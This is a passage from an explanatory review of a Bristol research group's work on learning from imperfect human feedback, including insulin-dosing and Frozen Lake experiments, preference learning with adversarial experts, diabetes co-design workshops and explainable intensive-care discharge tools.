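| Frozen Lake, easy | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Frozen Lake, medium | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Frozen Lake, hard | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |

On Taxi, where the agent collects a passenger and drives them to a destination, choosing the queries made almost no difference. Erskine and colleagues suspected this was because Taxi has many good routes. If two turns are equally good, the agent stays uncertain about which is best and uses up queries on a choice that hardly matters.

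They tested the explanation on Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a grid with holes in it. One map had several routes, while three had narrow gates that the agent must pass through. As they expected, the advantage of chosen queries was largest on the hardest map, but it was smaller on the easiest gated map than on the map with several routes. The results therefore fit the explanation only roughly, and the researchers call for more work on it.

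In the last experiment, the agent controlled insulin for three virtual people with type 1 diabetes, in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments. At each step the agent received the current blood-glucose reading, recent carbohydrates, insulin still active in the body and the time of day, and chose one of six doses. Five simulated trainers, with consistency levels from 0.3 to 0.9, judged its choices against those of an existing automatic controller.

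The measure was the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, averaged over all 2,000 training episodes. For the virtual adult it was 60.6% without feedback, 80.4% with random queries and 88.6% with chosen ones. Most of the gain came from having feedback at all. Random queries alone produced 19.8 of the adult's 28 points, or about 71%, and the proportion was about 72% for the child and 80% for the adolescent. Choosing the queries added about five to eight points for each of the three.

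These averages cover the whole of training, including the agent's poor early attempts, so they do not show how well the finished agent controls glucose. The comparison also leaves out the automatic controller that supplied the right answers. The agent may have been slowly learning to copy a controller that already worked better.

The amount of feedback is also far more than people could provide. The trainers judged 10% of the time, and an episode could last 480 steps. If that means a tenth of all steps, each trainer gave up to 96,000 judgements over the 2,000 episodes. The group has done design work with people who have diabetes, but no patient or clinician acted as a trainer here. Erskine and colleagues list collecting data from people as future work. Such data would matter most for the chosen queries, which pick out the hardest cases, as in activity recognition.

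Both Bristol methods also keep a separate entry for every action in every situation, which restricts them to problems with few distinct situations. The glucose agent divides its readings into six ranges, so it treats 111 and 179 mg/dL as the same reading but 109 and 111 as different ones. A judgement about one range has no effect on the next. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz address this in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* by training a neural network to generalise from the feedback, though they too tested their method only in simulation.

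### Learning without a reward to check against

Many other researchers ask people to compare two stretches of behaviour instead of judging one action. The agent learns a reward from these comparisons, which is useful when nobody can write a good reward in advance. Santos-Rodriguez co-authored *Relatively Rational*, a 2024 workshop paper led by Yamagata. *Relatively Rational* estimates trainers' relative reliability from their choices between pairs of actions.

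But with no reward from the environment, something else has to reveal who is reliably wrong. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use the majority. Their method gives each expert a trust value α, which can be negative, and learns it together with the reward. If behaviour A earns R(A) and behaviour B earns R(B), the probability that the expert prefers A is

σ(α(R(A) − R(B)))

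where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With a reward difference of 2, an expert with α = 1 prefers A 88% of the time. An expert with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = −1 prefers A only 12% of the time.

Reversing the sign of every reward and every α leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons alone are not enough to tell which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in everybody and a reward of zero, so the first updates follow the larger group. In tests on artificial data, the method learned the correct version about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones. With one reliable expert and three adversarial ones, it learned the reversed version in all 200 runs.

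The Bristol agent could learn from a single trainer who was usually wrong (C = 0.2) because it could check the trainer's feedback against the game's reward. The Bristol method therefore suits an engineer who trusts the reward more than the trainers. An engineer without a good reward needs the other approach, which requires reliable experts to outnumber adversarial ones.

Hosseini and colleagues also moved from small grids to simulated robots with continuous movement. With one adversarial expert out of four, their agent succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into a target, while a standard method that gave all experts equal weight almost never succeeded. They confirmed that a reliably wrong expert can be useful, since replacing a random expert with an adversarial one usually improved results when comparisons were scarce. However, an expert who reversed their answers only some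 of the time received a trust value near zero. These experts were also simulated, and each had one trust value for all situations. Hosseini and colleagues cite 2025 work by Czempin and others that lets expertise vary with the situation, but its main experiments assume that nobody is adversarial.

A minority may also want something different. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, ask everybody in a crowd to judge the same pairs and weight each person according to the pattern of agreement among them. They too assume that a majority shares a goal, but their method can pick out a group whose answers consistently differ, so an engineer could learn a separate reward for it. The simulated users mostly erred between 15% and 40% of the time, a range Chhan and colleagues chose because an earlier study had found human error rates of 12% to 37%.

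People who disagree are not always mistaken, as with the musicians who heard different chords. In the Bristol method, though, a trainer with a different goal can have the same low C as one who misunderstands the task, and the agent reverses the answers of both.

### Language models

The group has studied a similar problem in language models, with software in place of the unreliable trainers. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) train a model to prefer the more accurate of two summaries. The preferences come from several automatic measures of accuracy, because collecting new human annotations is expensive. Santos-Rodriguez also supervised a related doctoral thesis, "Towards Factuality in Abstractive Summarisation via Preferences", listed by the University of Bristol.

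People contribute a little more in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026), which the fellowship supported. The model checks a claim against a document using a strategy taught to language students for true-or-false questions. It looks first for what the text states explicitly and then for what it implies. A smaller model learns from worked answers supplied by a larger one, so the human contribution is the general strategy, and nobody judges the model's answers while it trains.

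## How are the people who will use a system involved in its design?

The group's glucose experiment used virtual patients and simulated trainers, so it could not show what people with diabetes want from such a system or what information they would be willing to give it. Santos-Rodriguez has taken part in two projects that asked future users directly, one with people who have diabetes and one with intensive-care staff.

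### Designing with people who have diabetes

The diabetes project lasted 18 months and involved 15 people with type 1 diabetes, design researchers who study how people use computers, machine-learning researchers and a start-up company. The patients were 24 to 69 years old and had lived with diabetes for 3 to 34 years. Each received a smartwatch, a year's subscription to a continuous glucose monitor and the start-up's app. In workshops between August 2019 and February 2020, they listed what affects their blood sugar, drew storyboards and sketched the app they would like.

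Ayobi, Stawarz and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Designing Personal Health?*, looked back on the project through interviews with 17 people, including eight of the patients, three design researchers, three machine-learning researchers and three people from the start-up. Some of the interviewees also co-wrote the paper. The groups did not include clinicians, so the study cannot show where their wishes would have differed from those of patients.

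The sharpest conflict was over data. The machine-learning researchers needed detailed records, but the patients did not want an app that made them log things by hand. The team had not planned to collect data and had to go back for ethical approval, so the machine-learning researchers worked with simulated data in the meantime. The team also could not find a way to share patients' data with the start-up under data-protection law. The start-up therefore limited its contact with the patients, and the workshops informed its future plans instead of the product it was building.

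The patients also sketched apps that would predict their blood glucose. The machine-learning researchers doubted that this was possible, and one warned that big errors could be fatal. The researchers preferred to display recurring patterns.

In another exercise, the researchers asked the patients for their decision rules in the form "if going to eat, then take insulin". One patient objected that an omelette with salad needs no insulin. The researchers also showed a chart that flagged unusual glucose readings, but the patients pointed out that a high reading may be expected and under control. They wanted to know why a reading was unusual, which the chart could not show.

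The patients also disagreed with each other. One group counted about fifty factors that might affect blood sugar and struggled to fit them into one design. A 70-year-old whose main exercise was walking the dogs had little use for the exercise measures that others wanted. The patients agreed that an app would have to be personalised, but none of their mock-ups showed how to do this.

In *Co-designing opportunities for Human-Centred Machine Learning*, Stawarz, Katz and colleagues (2023) describe how patients changed the design. The team had set out to support everyday decisions, but the patients already had rules they trusted for ordinary days and wanted help when they were ill, travelling or had made a mistake, such as injecting the wrong dose. The patients kept raising these situations, so the researchers devoted the last workshop to them.

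This made the machine-learning problem harder, because unusual situations have the least past data. Stawarz and colleagues therefore responded to what patients told them by proposing different tools for different situations, some of which did not use machine learning. For a late lunch, a simple statistical model or an alert might be enough. For a planned holiday, they suggested checklists and expert systems, which follow rules written by specialists instead of learning from data. For an emergency, the app could provide a step-by-step guide.

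The patients also invented new forms of annotation. In one storyboard, a person who realises they are ill tells the app when the illness began, and the app keeps readings from that period separate. Patients wanted to be able to reject a suggestion and give a reason, or mark a day as a poor example because they had recorded so little. These annotations contain more information than the right-or-wrong judgements in the group's reinforcement-learning experiments. A plain "wrong" counts against a dose whenever the same situation recurs, while "wrong, because I'm on holiday" could limit the correction to holidays. This is an example of the "actionable" feedback that the fellowship later promised.

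These ideas remained storyboards and paper prototypes. The start-up's app was an early working version without machine learning, and none of the patients found it useful.

### What intensive-care staff asked for

For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three resident doctors, who rank below consultants, and four nurses from the intensive care unit of a large Bristol teaching hospital. In October 2026 the journal *JMIR Human Factors* accepted a revised version, *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Transparent and Trustworthy Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2026), also based on seven interviewees.

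The clinicians talked in two groups by video call for about 35 minutes. They first discussed how they make decisions and explain them to colleagues, then what they would want from a system that explains its recommendations. To make the discussion concrete, the researchers described two patients, a 32-year-old woman recovering from sepsis and a 68-year-old man with pneumonia who had come off oxygen the day before and now needed it again. The researchers then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

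One nurse described good measurements as only "stage 1" of the decision to discharge a patient. Staff are more cautious with someone who has already returned to intensive care several times than with someone recovering from a first operation, even if their measurements are equally good. They also look at the patient from the end of the bed. A delirious patient may need constant attention, which is hard to capture in data. A patient who is well enough to leave may have to stay because no suitable ward has a bed, or because the specialists they need don't work at weekends.

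The staff wanted evidence more than recommendations. One doctor would trust a list of factors in favour of discharge more than repeated messages that the patient could go. Another disliked the idea of a computer recommending an action, but would treat an alert as a reason to look again. A third expected the team to "respectfully ignore" a recommendation that did not fit the patient, and said they did this all the time.

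Clark and colleagues drew four design recommendations from the interviews:

- Put a short summary inside the software that staff already use, with more detail a click away.
- Show explanations next to bedside observations, the patient's history and practical matters such as free beds.
- Word suggestions so that clinicians still think for themselves.
- Help staff describe a patient's condition to colleagues at handover, for example by organ system, as they often do already.

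The third recommendation is harder to follow than it sounds. One nurse thought staff would accept "options available to you" more readily than an instruction, but a doctor worried that a list of three options would stop them thinking of a fourth. The friendlier wording could therefore cause the problem the recommendation is meant to prevent. The second recommendation also carries a risk. If the screen shows a note about delirium beside a score that doesn't account for delirium, a busy clinician may assume the score includes it.

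The interview questions covered what information a system should give clinicians, but not what clinicians would want to tell the system. When a team respectfully ignores a recommendation, its reason is the kind of annotation the fellowship aimed to use, but the study did not explore how staff might record it.

### What an explanation can give back

A system returns information to the people who use it through explanations. The arrow interface did this by showing a moving decision boundary, but that method does not carry over to patient records. Santos-Rodriguez's 2020 transparency workshop taught another approach, *surrogate explainers*, which imitate a complex model with a simpler one, often only around a single case. *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency* (Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues, 2022) describes the workshop's slides, videos and programming exercises.

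Suppose a complex model predicts that the man with pneumonia, whose temperature is 37.9 °C, is not ready for discharge. An engineer first divides each measurement into readable ranges, such as temperatures above and below 37.5 °C, then generates many similar imaginary patients and records the complex model's prediction for each. Finally, the engineer fits a simple model to those predictions to find which ranges matter most.

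Each choice affects the explanation. If the complex model's prediction changes at 37.5 °C but the engineer splits the range at 38.5 °C, the simple model groups this man with people who have normal temperatures and may understate the effect of his fever. Sokol and colleagues therefore teach people to choose and test each part separately. They consider these techniques only diagnostic tools until someone understands their properties well enough to interpret the output. The materials are for students, researchers and engineers, so a clinician would still depend on an engineer to choose well.

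A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for a model's prediction to change. In the arrow interface, a person supplied the direction of that change. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*, Small, Clark and colleagues (2023) present LocalFACE, a method in which the computer supplies the direction instead. They applied it to an existing classifier, trained on records from the Bristol Royal Infirmary and a US database, that predicts whether a patient is ready to leave intensive care.

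LocalFACE starts from a patient whom the classifier rates as not ready and finds the 50 most similar patients in the records. It scores each by

f(xᵢ) / (1 + dᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the predicted probability that patient i is ready and dᵢ is their distance from the starting patient. A neighbour with a probability of 0.6 at distance 1 scores 0.30, while one with a probability of 0.8 at distance 3 scores only 0.20. The method moves part of the way towards the highest scorer, then repeats the search until the prediction changes to "ready".

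It then links real patients who lie between the start and the end, allowing only links that pass through regions with plenty of records, and picks the shortest route. Each step therefore passes through conditions similar to those of real patients. For one feverish patient on a ventilator, the route was to lower the patient's temperature and blood bicarbonate and wean them off the ventilator.

A doctor could compare those steps with the treatment plan. But the route describes how this patient differs from patients who were ready, not what treatment would achieve. For example, paracetamol might lower the patient's temperature without curing the infection. The data also lacked information on medication and organ support, which Small and colleagues hoped to add.

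Explanations matter most when the clinician and the classifier disagree. Of the 2,806 test patients, the classifier rated 107 as not ready for discharge, although clinicians had discharged them successfully. For one of them, the route to a "ready" rating included a shorter stay in intensive care, which nobody can arrange after the fact, and a brief return to a ventilator halfway through.

Small and colleagues suggest that this explanation might prompt the clinician to reconsider the discharge. But the discharge went well, so the explanation would have supported the wrong decision. A useful test would therefore have to measure whether explanations help clinicians tell good predictions from bad ones, as well as whether clinicians like the explanations. The paper reports no such test and leaves an assessment with intensive-care clinicians to future work.

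In *TraCE*, Clark, Small and colleagues (2023) use counterfactuals to score a patient's progress over time. The score compares the patient's latest change with the changes that would bring them closer to discharge or to death. It ranges from −1 to 1, with higher scores meaning better progress. In stored US records, it averaged 0.08 for 500 patients who went home and −0.03 for 500 who died in hospital. The difference was statistically significant, but scores varied so much within each group (standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.07) that a patient's average would be a poor guide to the outcome. The method suits the interviewed clinicians' interest in trends, but a single number leaves out the supporting factors that one doctor wanted to see. Clark, Small and colleagues suggest a clinical dashboard but describe their application as illustrative.

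### How far the published evidence goes

The University of Bristol had promised to create decision-support tools together with intensive-care clinicians from the local hospital trust, and the collaboration did happen. Three trust employees co-wrote the interview study, and one of them, Christopher Bourdeaux, also co-wrote the progress-score paper.

For such a tool, users normally state their requirements, designers build a prototype, users try it, and finally staff use it in patient care. The intensive-care interviews belong to the first stage. LocalFACE and the progress score are prototypes in a technical sense, since they run on stored records, but neither paper reports that clinicians tried them. Both also appeared before the interview study, so they are not evidence that its recommendations shaped a tool. The diabetes project reached paper prototypes, and its workshops ended before the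 fellowship began. None of these papers reports that patients or clinicians tested the group's machine-learning tools, or that the tools were used in care.

Other researchers have gone a stage further. Jung's *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* reports a formative usability study, which looks for faults while designers can still fix them.

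Small interview studies are still useful for finding out what designers have overlooked. If 20% of clinicians have a concern, a random group of seven has a 79% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁷). If only 5% have it, the chance falls to 30%. Seven people are therefore likely to include someone with each common concern, but they can easily miss a rare one, and they cannot show how common any concern is. These seven were also not a random sample, because the researchers recruited them by word of mouth at one hospital. Staffing problems kept consultants out of the interviews, though some commented on the write-up. Their absence is a serious gap for a discharge tool, because a consultant had judged the patient ready in the LocalFACE example.

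The diabetes workshops had a similar gap. Most of the patients were white men with years of experience, and none was newly diagnosed. One woman who had used insulin for 30 years thought a decision-support app could be very helpful to people who had just been diagnosed. The finding that patients don't want help with routine decisions may not apply to newly diagnosed patients.

People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. In the workshops, the patients did not want to track their data by hand, but in the later interviews they said they would do it to help the machine-learning researchers. Researchers would need a trial with a working app to find out how much patients would actually record over several months.
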